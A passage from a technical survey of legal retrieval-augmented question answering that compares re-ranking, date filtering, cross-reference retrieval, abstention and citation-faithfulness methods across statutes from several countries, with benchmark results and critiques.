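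Adding the law's name did not seem to help. On questions whose correct section had no cross-references, the right chunk gained only the name, and the success rate fell from 88.4% to 86.8%. Other chunks had gained summaries, which could have led the search to return them instead, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the name. The name probably helps most when the question also contains it, as in the Evelozcity example.

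### Re-ranking the results

After the search, many systems use a second model to read the question together with each candidate passage and reorder the passages. This re-ranking can work well on statutes. In the best Polish system, a language model reordered the top forty articles and put the correct one first for 72.3% of questions, compared with 44.7% without re-ranking.

The better ranking of the articles hardly improved the citations. With it, the answering model cited the correct article for 67.3% of questions, compared with 66.0% after a plain keyword search. The model could read up to ten articles, so it often received the correct one whether that article ranked first or fifth.

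Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, trained a re-ranker to predict how much each passage contributes to the answer. They used 1,116 questions on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B:

1. A model answers a question using ten retrieved passages.
2. A program removes passages in different combinations and records how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. From these changes, it estimates a contribution score for each passage.
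3. A small re-ranking model learns to predict the score from the question and the passage.
4. For a new question, the re-ranker scores 50 candidates and passes the best ten to the answering model.

When the search ranked the 50 candidates by similarity, the paragraphs that experts had cited ranked 37.4 on average. Random order would average 25.5, so ranking by similarity did worse than random order. Re-ranking moved these paragraphs to an average of 11.1 for Mistral and 12.0 for Llama.

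| Model | Similarity ranking | General re-ranker | Contribution-trained re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.8% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

The percentages are the share of cited sentences that an automatic checker judged to be supported by their sources. In one example, the question was about disclosure of evidence under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but eight of the ten passages from the original search were about media cases under Article 10. The model presented the wrong legal doctrine, and re-ranking corrected this.

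The gain in finding the experts' own citations was much smaller. F1 for exact matches rose from 8.9 to 9.4 for Mistral and from 9.9 to 10.3 for Llama, so both models still mostly cited other paragraphs.

Another weakness of the training signal is that it measures a passage's influence on the answer, not its legal authority. A GDPR passage that causes a model to give the wrong answer about Saudi Arabia gets a high score. A re-ranker trained this way could learn to promote passages that cause conflation, unless its training also uses information about which law applies.

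### Can similarity represent dates and legal rank?

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, argues that better embeddings can't solve these problems. Similarity measures how closely a passage matches a question, but whether a rule applies depends on other facts, including when it was in force, which official act made it valid and how it relates to higher-ranking law.

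De Martim's example is Article 6 of Brazil's constitution, which lists social rights. An amendment added housing to the list in 2000. If someone asks whether the constitution included the right to housing in 1999, the current text may match the question best because it mentions housing, but it leads to the wrong answer. The versions share most of their words, and their similarity scores don't show which one was in force in 1999.

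The search step can also rank a ministry's notice above the statute that overrides it. This can happen when the notice uses the same everyday words as the question and the statute uses formal terms, because cosine similarity doesn't account for which text legally prevails.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the number of dimensions in the embedding vectors limits how many different sets of k documents a search can return. In a large enough collection, no wording of the question will return certain sets of k provisions together as the top k results.

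### Filtering by metadata

A system can store the country, type of instrument and dates in force with each provision, and exclude unsuitable versions before it compares any vectors. It then doesn't have to infer dates and legal rank from similarity. Filtering also leaves fewer documents to tell apart, which should ease the limit that Weller and colleagues describe.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested a date filter on 312 questions about six German statutes. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to the termination of a lease in February 2025. The objection is valid because the requirement for a handwritten signature ended on 1 January. The program extracts the date from the question and keeps only the versions in force at that time, while a language model identifies the applicable law. A similarity search then selects the provisions.

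The table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct legal conclusion on questions that turned on a single provision.

| Model | Version needed | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than the model's training data | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than the model's training data | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Since replaced | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 |
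| ChatGPT-5.2 | Since replaced | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Since replaced | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 |

These gains come from the whole retrieval system, not the date filter alone. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter on a subset of questions, they reported a "substantial drop in accuracy" but gave no figure. Web search was less reliable for older events. Its scores, out of 1, were about 0.20 to 0.24 lower on questions set before late October 2014 than on later ones.

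De Martim objects to simple metadata for several reasons. If a system stores a complete copy of the law after every amendment, unchanged provisions appear many times and can fill the top k results with duplicates. A law may also enter into force on one date and apply from another, so a single date field can be wrong. Courts can change what a provision means without changing its text, as Brazil's Supreme Court did several times with the presumption of innocence.

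The first two objections are reasons to keep better records rather than abandon filters. A program can store each version of a provision once, with separate fields for its different dates. Court interpretations are harder to track because someone has to record which ruling affects which provision and when. The German results suggest that a fairly simple filter works well for ordinary amendments, which are common. According to *NitiBench+*, legislators have at some point amended 25% of the sections cited in an earlier Thai benchmark, and after two years 2.3% of the benchmark's citations no longer matched the current text.

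Filters can also remove the right law. A question may omit the date or country, or the program may misread either one. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes this risk in a system that used word patterns to select US unemployment insurance provisions. Patterns with very specific terms or numbers could miss provisions that expressed the same rule differently.

A safer option is to move likely laws up the ranking without deleting the rest. One of the Polish systems did this by giving a large bonus to articles from the act named in the question. The model then cited the correct article for 70.3% of questions, as often as when it received that article directly. A similar search without the bonus reached 67.7%, so the benefit may be small. The program identified the right act every time, so these results don't show how well the method recovers from choosing the wrong one.

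Legal rank is a poor basis for a strict filter. If a user asks what Saudi law says about reporting breaches, a filter that keeps only statutes will exclude the implementing regulation and its 72-hour deadline. It seems better to filter by country and date when the question makes them clear, and to label each remaining passage with its instrument and rank.

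## Questions whose answer is spread over a statute, a decree and a notice

Labelling each retrieved passage with its source helps only if the search has found every source the answer needs. A statute may impose a duty, a decree may set the conditions for that duty, and a ministry's notice may give the figure. A correct answer has to combine all three and credit each part to its source.

### Why one provision is not enough

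*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives an example from South Korea. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a company counted as a small or medium enterprise when it filed its annual report in March 2017. Answering this requires at least five provisions from four layers of law. The statute defines the category, and its enforcement decree (a presidential regulation that fills in the details) sets tests for revenue, assets and independence. An annex to the decree lists a revenue ceiling for each industry. New ceilings took effect in 2015, but an addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018.

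Someone who compared the company's revenue only with the annex could easily get the wrong answer. The addendum can also mislead, because it still appears in the official text of the decree although it is no longer in effect.

Filtering by date doesn't always find the right figure. Each autumn, the US tax authorities issue a document called a Revenue Procedure, which sets many income tax amounts for the following tax year. A system that picks the latest one in December will therefore apply next year's amounts to this year's tax.

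Some passages can't be understood without the provision they cite. In an example from *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), a passage provides for repaying the police's costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". It answers a question about who gets repaid when an officer fails to complete training through their own fault, but only paragraph 4(1) mentions fault. *CRAwLeR* includes Danish and Polish test questions of this kind. The best systems it tested put the right passage in the top ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones, even after a language model had added an explanation to each passage.

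### RegOps-Bench

*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces RegOps-Bench, a benchmark built from South Korea's rules on spending government research money. It has 718 articles from 12 documents across five tiers of authority.

| Tier | Type of document | Documents | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statutes | 3 | 198 |
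| 2 | Enforcement decrees | 2 | 147 |
| 3 | Enforcement rules | 3 | 98 |
| 4 | Administrative notices | 3 | 235 |
| 5 | Practitioner's manual | 1 | 40 |

Seven of the documents contain the research funding rules. Two cover related questions about value-added tax, and three are distractors on general science policy.

A program links the articles by looking for standard legal phrases. For example, "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" produces a delegation link from the statute to the decree and a matching link back. Other links record ordinary citations, definitions, required forms and the parts of each article. The program doesn't use a language model, so updating the links after an amendment takes little compute.

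Of the 231 questions, 56 come from an official FAQ, and a Gemini model wrote the other 175 from the same material. Ju and Lee sorted them into four difficulty levels. The last two columns of the table give citation F1, which combines citation precision and recall, for answers by Qwen3.6-35B. Ordinary RAG here means a similarity search with re-ranking, followed by a free-form answer with its citations listed at the end. RefWalk is Ju and Lee's own system.

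| Level | What makes a question this hard | Questions | Average provisions needed | Ordinary RAG | RefWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One provision, no conditions | 48 | 1.3 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
| L2 | A condition, or at least two provisions | 81 | 2.2 | 55.2 | 66.7 |
| L3 | Several documents, or many provisions or facts to consider | 45 | 5.7 | 29.3 | 33.6 |
| L4 | A condition combined with, for example, several documents or a sanction | 57 | 6.1 | 30.1 | 34.7 |

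Ordinary RAG's score falls by more than half between the easiest and hardest levels. RefWalk scores higher at every level, by about 11 points on the two easier levels but less than 5 on the two harder ones, where following links between documents should help most.

The scores for each level are only a rough measure of how well a system combines instruments. Of the 231 questions, 63 need more than one document, and a third of the L4 questions need only one. Ju and Lee don't report a separate score for the 63. Like most citation scores, the level scores don't separate conflation from other errors.

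The answer keys probably make results on the harder questions look worse than they are. Fixed rules added some provisions to the keys, such as an article on prior approval for questions about exceptions. When four research administrators checked 60 questions, at least two flagged unnecessary provisions for 25.5% of the model-written questions but for none of the official ones. An answer that sensibly leaves out such a provision loses recall. In *KoBLEX*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this problem in their 226 questions on Korean statutes by excluding any question that a smaller set of provisions could answer.

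RefWalk's citation F1 did not fall steeply on the official questions. From L1 to L4 it was 47.3, 56.3, 51.9 and 53.2, compared with 87.3, 71.6, 29.0 and 30.3 on the model-written questions. The official averages are uncertain because each level except L2 had only about ten questions. But the harder official questions need about three provisions each, while the model-written ones need more than six, so long answer keys may explain much of the drop on the model-written set.

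### How RefWalk follows cross-references

RefWalk changes both the search and the answer format. The search has four steps:

1. A language model reduces the question to a topic and four conditions: who is acting, when, how much is involved and in what situation. For a question about whether buying a graphics processor for over 30 million won needs prior approval, the topic is prior approval for equipment purchases, and the amount and the timing become conditions.
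2. The program writes three versions of the query. The narrow version is the original question, the wide version has only the topic and conditions, and the middle version has both.
3. A similarity search with the middle version finds a first set of articles. From up to ten of these, the program follows citation and delegation links one step to other articles. It multiplies the scores of these linked articles by 0.7, because the evidence for them is indirect.
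4. A re-ranking model orders the candidates separately for each version of the query. The program then merges the three rankings and passes the ten best articles to the answering model.

The merging uses each article's best position in any of the three rankings. For an article d, the score is

score(d) = max over v of 1 / (k + rank_v(d))

where v is the version of the query and k is 60. Suppose article A ranks 2nd for the wide query but 40th and 45th for the others, and article B ranks 15th for all three. A scores 1/62 = 0.016 and B scores 1/75 = 0.013, so A comes first. The more common method adds the three values, giving A 0.036 and B 0.040, so B would win. Taking the maximum protects an article that only one version of the query can find, such as a notice with none of the question's everyday words.

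In practice, the maximum helped only at L3, where the search found 44.0% of the needed provisions, compared with 36.2% when it used the sum. The sum was slightly better at the other three levels.

RefWalk also multiplies the final score of any passage from the manual by 0.7, so that higher-ranking law comes first. Under this formula, a manual passage ranked first gets the same score as a 27th-ranked passage from another document. This will nearly always keep the manual passage out of the top ten, even though Ju and Lee describe the multiplier as a "soft tie-break" that still lets a strong match through. The answering model is therefore unlikely to see a procedural detail that appears only in the manual.

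Overall, following the links raised the share of needed provisions in the top ten from 57.9% to 60.6%, and the full method raised it to 63.8%. The full method found every needed provision for 45.9% of questions, but for only six of the 57 at L4, the hardest level, so the model had to answer the other 51 without all the provisions it needed.

#### Evidence from other laws

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, studied the same problem in Korean fire-safety law, where a statute, decree, rule and technical standard can each contain part of an answer. One real question was whether an open corridor counts towards a storey's floor area. The fire-safety decree defines a "windowless floor" as one whose openings total no more than a thirtieth of its floor area, and refers to a decree under the Building Act for how to measure that area. A similarity search easily finds the first decree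 but can miss the second, because the relevant passage doesn't mention fire safety or windows.

One retrieval method gives a bonus to provisions that the top 15 results cite. The bonus is smaller when either the citing or the cited provision has many links, so a definitions article that many provisions cite doesn't crowd out the rest. If S is a provision's similarity score and B its bonus, the new score is S + 0.3 × B × (1 − S), which mainly raises the scores of provisions with low similarity. On 876 questions that the public had sent to the authorities, this raised recall in the top ten from 48.7% to 53.3% with one embedding model. With a better embedding model, recall rose only from 53.8% to 54.7%.

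Results elsewhere also vary. Karimi, Safayani and Basiri (2026), in *TUSI*, report gains of up to 8 points on Persian law. Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026), in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, added the provisions that each search result cited in a test on 12,037 German court cases. For sentence-length chunks, recall per thousand words rose from 2.28 to 2.40, but it fell below its starting value when they counted the added text. They linked provisions only within single codes, so the test provides little evidence about links from a statute to a decree.

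The Korean tests are fairer to the method in one respect, since the number of places was fixed and a linked provision could be included only in place of another. It seems best to use links to find candidate provisions and then re-rank them, instead of adding every cited provision to the model's input.

A better set of provisions may also make no difference if the model already knows the law. Bae gave four models different selections of the law and had them write programs that decide whether a company is a small or medium enterprise. Retrieving provisions by following references did not consistently beat a fixed list of the main articles across the four models. But it greatly helped Claude Opus 5.5 with companies that the addendum covered. For 2015, its programs matched 93.5% of these companies' own statements of their status, compared with 34.8% when it was given the fixed list.

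One program that lacked the addendum still gave the right result for several years by applying a three-year grace period from the statute. A test that checks only outcomes would miss that the legal basis was wrong.

### Listing claims under the rule they come from

RefWalk also changes the order in which the model writes. In ordinary RAG, the model writes its answer and then lists its sources on the last line, so readers can't tell which source supports which sentence. RefWalk makes the model first list its claims, each under the identifier of the article it comes from, and then write the answer. The model must also note the paragraph and any exceptions.

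One L4 question came from an institution that had outsourced work to a university and a research institute abroad. It wanted to increase the budget for paying them, and asked how to handle the transfers and supporting documents. RefWalk produced these claims, shortened here:

| Article | Claims listed under it |
|---|---|
| Enforcement Decree, Article 24 (tier 2) | Paragraph 1: each project needs a separate account in the information system. Paragraph 4: the institution may open an integrated account, unless it is one of certain excluded types. |
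| Cost-Use Standards, Article 28 (tier 4) | Paragraph 3: money transferred to the overseas institution counts as spent. Paragraph 4: the institution must keep contracts and proof of transfer. Paragraph 5: departing from the original spending plan requires prior approval and an amended agreement. |

The final answer then included instructions for the institution to get approval before increasing the budget, citing Article 28(5), and to keep the documents listed in Article 28(4). A reader can check each of these statements against a single paragraph. The answer combines a decree and a notice without attributing the content of one to the other.

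The format controls the list of claims, but the final answer is still free text, and in this example it lost some detail. The answer mentioned the integrated account in a sentence that cites only Article 24(1), though the list had correctly placed it under Article 24(4). It also added an exception for exchange-rate changes that doesn't appear in the published list. Article 28(5) does contain this exception, but the model could have added a false one just as easily. Showing users the list as well as the answer would make such additions easier to spot.

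The model cited two of the five articles in the answer key and no others, which gave a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. It missed three more articles from the Cost-Use Standards.

#### What the format gains and costs

Ju and Lee separated the effect of the search from that of the format by running RefWalk's search with the ordinary way of answering. These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B:

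| Search | Answer format | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Free text, sources at the end | 52.3 | 50.6 | 46.7 |
| RefWalk | Free text, sources at the end | 57.0 | 56.3 | 51.8 |
| RefWalk | Claims listed under rules | 68.0 | 53.6 | 54.9 |

Most of the gain in precision comes from the format, and most of the gain in F1 from the better search. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, precision rose from 52.6 with ordinary RAG to 65.7 with the full RefWalk. The score for the content of Gemini's claims stayed at 41.7, so its citations became more accurate but its answers did not improve overall.

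Some of the improvement may come from the instructions that accompany the format. RefWalk's prompt repeats the question's topic and conditions, but the ordinary prompt doesn't. In a second test, on US health privacy rules, RefWalk's prompt also told the model to cite as little as possible, normally one rule per question. In that test, citation F1 rose from 73.3 to 85.3 with RefWalk's format, but nobody tested the ordinary format with the same instruction.

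A larger gap in the evidence is that neither score checks whether each claim is under the right article. A model that swapped the decree's condition and the notice's figure could still do well on both scores. The format makes such conflation errors much easier for a reader to find, but the experiments don't show how often it prevents them.

The format also makes the model more cautious, which lowered recall by 2.7 points for the 35-billion-parameter model and 4.6 for the 4-billion one. When Ju and Lee supplied all the right articles among closely linked distractors, the format still had slightly higher precision than ordinary RAG (85.2 against 82.3) but a lower F1 (67.4 against 70.3). Without distractors, its F1 was 6.9 points lower than ordinary RAG's. The format therefore helps most when the search returns many irrelevant articles.

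Ju and Lee accept this trade-off because they consider a false citation more dangerous than a missing one, which they say only leaves an answer incomplete. That is reasonable for an optional detail. But when a rule has an exception in another instrument, leaving out the exception can reverse the answer, as with the addendum on small and medium enterprises.

RefWalk was modestly slower than ordinary RAG, taking 9.4 seconds per question compared with 7.5. It still outperformed ordinary RAG when the score required the exact paragraph or item, although F1 fell to 38.1 for RefWalk and 29.0 for ordinary RAG.

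### When one of the linked documents is missing

Even a good search often misses a provision, so it matters whether the model notices that one is missing. Chae and colleagues tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o wrote from pairs of linked documents. In each pair, the first document refers to the second for a detail, as the fire-safety decree does for floor area. The team removed 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first document alone.

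Each model answered the questions with no documents, with both documents, and with only the first. Every question included the option that it can't be answered from the information given, which was the correct choice when the second document was missing. The table gives percentages of questions.

| Model | No documents: correct | Both documents: correct | Both documents: declined | First document only: declined (correct) |
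|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4 | 81.7 | 8.1 | 52.3 |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1 | 84.5 | 5.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 79.5 | 5.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5 | 86.1 | 4.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 85.2 | 13.4 | 72.1 |

The models did well when given both documents. When given only the first, they gave a definite answer to between 28% and 57% of the questions, despite instructions to use only the supplied text. GPT-4o was the most cautious, but it also declined to answer 13.4% of the questions when it had both documents.

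Chae and colleagues treat these definite answers as hallucinations, but some were probably true. The models answered more than half the questions correctly with no documents, so they may have remembered the missing rule. A true answer can still mislead readers about its source. If a model has seen only the fire-safety decree and gives the Building Act decree's way of measuring floor area, a reader will assume that the fire-safety decree contains it. The test didn't ask for citations, so it can't show how often the models would have attributed a rule to the wrong document.

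Further training on legal text made the two Qwen models more accurate when they were given either no documents or both, but less likely to decline to answer when one was missing. A model trained on more legal text may be more likely to fill gaps from memory.

These models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, removed the correct option from 1,670 questions about what US court cases had held and added "none of these" as a choice. Six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38–86% of these questions. Most of the six were inexpensive, and all ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better. The most cautious system tested, which returns probabilities instead of text, picked a wrong holding in 30% of these questions, but it rejected the correct holding in 26% of the questions that had one.

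Training may help. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built training data that favours declining to answer when the supporting passage is absent. A simpler safeguard uses the links between provisions and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Before the model answers, a program can check whether any retrieved provision delegates a detail to one the search did not return. The program can then fetch that provision or tell the user which document is missing.

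## When the right texts are retrieved and the answer still mixes them up

Even if a search returns every provision needed for the answer, the model still has to keep them apart while it writes. It can take a number from one passage and a citation from another, or answer from memory and then cite whichever passage looks suitable.

The earlier answer credited Saudi Arabia's 72-hour deadline to Article 20 of the Personal Data Protection Law instead of to the implementing regulation. If the search returned the right article of the regulation, the model may have taken the figure from it but cited the wrong passage. Or it may have produced the figure from its training and cited Article 20 because that article covers breaches in Saudi Arabia. Clearer labels on the passages should help in the first case, but may do little in the second, where the model didn't use the passages to find the number.

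### How a model links a figure to its law

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, use the term binding for the way a model keeps track of which items in its input belong together. In a legal question, one group of bound items might be a law's name and its deadline. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways in which a model could retrieve the deadline when someone asks about a particular law:

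- **Positional:** the model registers that the law is in, say, the second group, and retrieves the deadline from the second group.
- **Lexical:** the model retrieves the deadline from whichever group contains the law's name.
- **Reflexive:** the model uses a pointer that starts from the deadline and leads back to it, which works only if the deadline appears in the input.

Earlier research mostly supported the positional mechanism, and the paper describes how it fails as the number of groups grows. This matters for legal search because many systems give the model ten or more passages at once.

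Each mechanism would plausibly produce a different legal error. A model that relies on position could take the deadline from a neighbouring passage. A model that relies on names would have no name to match in a passage where the law is called only "this Law", which is another reason to label every chunk with its source. These are inferences from research on simple groups of items, and models may handle long provisions with exceptions differently. A developer could test for the positional error by shuffling the retrieved passages and checking whether the misattributed figure changes.

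### Right answers with incomplete citations

A low citation score can result from response failure, in which the documents don't support the answer, or from citation failure, in which the answer is right but the citations leave out some of the evidence. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates the two because no citations can support a wrong answer, so the citation score for such an answer is a poor measure of how well the model cites.

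One example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Giving the right date but citing only the second document is a citation failure.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on four sets of questions, with about 20 documents per question. Questions in two of the sets need only one document, while most in the other two need several. Every question has a known answer and known evidence, so the scoring doesn't depend on another model's judgement. The main score is citation recall on correctly answered questions. The table shows this score as a percentage for five models.

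| Model | One document (RepliQA) | Several news articles (NeoQA) | Several Wikipedia paragraphs (MuSiQue) | MuSiQue questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 93.8 | 87.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6 | 91.0 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 81.4 | 76.1 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 61.4 | 49.1 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 8.6 | 14.1 | 11.5 |

When one document was enough, every model with more than 3 billion parameters scored above 95%. All of them did worse when they had to combine documents. The table probably understates the gap between strong and weak models, because each model's recall covers only the questions it got right. Llama-3.3-70B's 49.1% comes from fewer than a third of the MuSiQue questions, which were probably the easier ones.

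Most models cited too few documents when the answer needed several. They usually cited the one that contained the answer word for word and left out the others needed to reach it. Most did better when no document stated the answer and they had to work it out, such as the time between two events. An exact match seems to lead models to cite that document and omit the others.

A missing citation can lead to a source conflation error, because readers assume that a citation covers the whole sentence. In the Korean fire-safety question, for example, an answer that defines a windowless floor but cites only the Building Act decree would attribute a fire-safety rule to that decree. The recall score doesn't count such cases separately, and none of the four question sets is about legislation.

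Buchmann and Gurevych also found that models cited better on MuSiQue when they had already seen the relevant facts in training, though results on the two single-document sets were mixed. They had expected worse citations, since the models would need the documents less. Knowing the answer may make it easier to recognise which documents support it.

#### Recovering the missing citations

A program can add citations that the model left out. Buchmann and Gurevych scored each document in three ways: how likely the model was to cite it, how strongly the model attended to it while writing the answer, and how well it matched the answer in a search. They combined the scores in a weighted average and cited the top documents. Across six models, this raised citation scores by at least 5% on average compared with the models' own citations.

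Attention scores worked best for longer answers and for answers that appeared in the source. Search was better at finding the earlier documents in a chain, because it also used the question. In one test, a search using the question and the correct answer found 70.4% of the MuSiQue evidence, a higher share than 13 of the 18 models cited. The missing documents were therefore often easy to find once the answer was known. Search would help less when several laws are nearly identical.

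### Citations added after the fact

A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. It calls a citation post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

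For example, suppose a model has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might cite a page that confirms this, and the citation would be correct but not faithful. It might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife just because the page contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

Wallat and colleagues tested for this kind of matching with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations:

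1. The model answered questions that people had typed into a search engine, using five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", and added it without any context to the end of another document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its input.
4. If the phrase appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

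| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for other facts | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is too strong. The figure measures how often models cited a document in which a phrase had been planted, not how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. Models can also cite several documents for one phrase, so some of these citations may have appeared alongside a citation of the original source. And a passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor Penguin" is somewhat relevant to a question about the largest penguin. The 12% figure for random documents is a cleaner measure.

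The system's design may also have made matching more likely. Command R+ first chose which documents to cite, then wrote an answer without citations, and then produced a version with citations. Wallat and colleagues tested only this model, and they acknowledge that adding the phrase could have changed how the model reached its answer.

For legal search, the two higher figures are more worrying than the 12%. Retrieved laws on the same subject are nearly all relevant, and they often contain the same phrases and numbers. A model that chooses citations by matching "72 hours" or "10^26 operations" will find several candidates and may have no good way to pick out the right one.

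A post-rationalised citation can become a source conflation error when the model's memory differs from the text it cites. If a model gives the 72-hour deadline from memory and cites Article 24 of the Saudi regulation, the answer is right and a reader can confirm it. But suppose a government shortens a deadline from 72 to 48 hours and the search returns the new version. A model that still answers 72 hours from memory and cites the new article has mixed old and new law.

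Developers can test for this directly. Wallat and colleagues propose, as one condition for a faithful citation, that changing the relevant information in the document should change the answer or how the model reaches it. Their experiment didn't test this condition, but developers could easily apply it to a legal question-answering system. For example, they could change "72" to "48" in the retrieved passage and check whether the answer changes too.

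### Fixing the source of each claim before writing

If a system records where each claim comes from before it writes anything, the model doesn't have to reconstruct the sources afterwards. Ju and Lee's format, which lists claims under the rule they come from, is a simple version of this idea. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, developed a more elaborate one for summarising several news articles:

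1. A language model splits each article into single claims and copies a supporting quotation for each. A program finds the quotation in the article and discards the claim if it can't.
2. The program groups claims from different articles if they make the same statement. Each group keeps the sources of all its claims.
3. The program selects the most important groups and gives each an identifier.
4. A language model writes the summary from these groups and ends every sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used.
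5. Another model checks each sentence against the cited text. The program tries to repair sentences that fail and deletes those it can't repair.

Every sentence in the summary can therefore be traced to a specific piece of source text. That text may not support the sentence, however, because the models can make mistakes when extracting, grouping or checking claims.

#### Where the gain comes from

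Guan tested source-finding on 450 statements that human annotators had each linked to at least two articles. The system found 64% of the sources with 75% precision, compared with 38% and 61% for Attribute First, an earlier method that selects source passages before writing. Both systems received finished statements and only had to locate their sources, so the result doesn't show how often either would mix up sources while writing.

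The improvement came mainly from the grouping step. Without it, the system found only 31% of the sources. Citing more documents wouldn't have been enough, since a control that always cited the two best matches found 57% of the sources with a precision of only 55%.

Guan also kept the claims and groups but added the citations after the summary was written. Citation precision fell only from 84% to 79%, but 11% of the sentences received no citation, and the rest cited fewer passages per claim (1.3 instead of 1.8). Adding citations afterwards therefore led to more missing sources than wrong ones, much as Buchmann and Gurevych found.

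#### Adapting the method to law

The grouping step that helps with news could cause source conflation in law. The system could treat the matching 72-hour rules in the GDPR and the Saudi regulation as one claim with two sources, a mistake that scoring methods can also make when they accept copies of a passage.

Putting the law's name in every claim should prevent this. Guan's system already prompts the model to restore missing names, dates and places so that each claim makes sense by itself, but the model can restore the wrong ones. For legislation, having a program copy the name from the document's metadata would be safer. The system also needs to test strictly whether two claims are equivalent. In Guan's tests, the precision of the groups fell from 90% to 71% without a check that each claim implies the other.

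The method could be especially useful when sources disagree, such as when a search returns two versions of a law. On a set of 245 news stories, Guan's system reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for a model simply prompted to summarise with citations. But it attributed the two sides to the right sources with only 73% accuracy.

The system costs about eight times as much as a single model call and adds 65 seconds per summary, but human checkers verified each claim in 9 seconds, compared with 31 seconds when the citations pointed to whole documents. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a legal memo that someone will check line by line, but probably not for a quick question.

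### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three commercial products that search legal databases before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Between March and May 2024, they asked each product 202 questions about US law and graded the responses by hand.

They first marked each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then put the correct responses into three further categories:

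- **Grounded:** the response cites valid and relevant sources for its main claims.
- **Misgrounded:** the response cites a source that doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply.
- **Ungrounded:** the response gives no source for its main claims.

In one example, a response correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The response is misgrounded because the case, though real, does not support the claim.

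Magesh and colleagues count both incorrect and misgrounded responses as hallucinations. A source conflation error could be either, depending on whether the rule itself was right. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one in six questions, and Westlaw on a third.

#### Search errors and writing errors

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare those documents with the responses and identify likely causes. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated response, and some responses had more than one cause.

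| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's results are the clearest evidence of failures at the writing stage. Its search often found relevant documents, but the model drew the wrong conclusions from them. In one response, the model presented a company's announcement about its own policy as a court's ruling, although the cited passage clearly attributed the statement to the company.

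"Inapplicable authority", the category closest to source conflation, covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court, as well as overruled cases. Multiplying these percentages by the hallucination rates suggests that inapplicable sources contributed to errors in roughly 6–8% of all responses. The true conflation rate could be lower, because relying on an overruled case doesn't always involve mixing up sources, or higher, because some reasoning errors do.

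#### Real sources that don't support the answer

Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004 by describing and citing a case about tax court deadlines under a different federal statute. The researchers who tested it couldn't tell whether the model had received too little of the case to identify the mismatch or had failed to use what it received.

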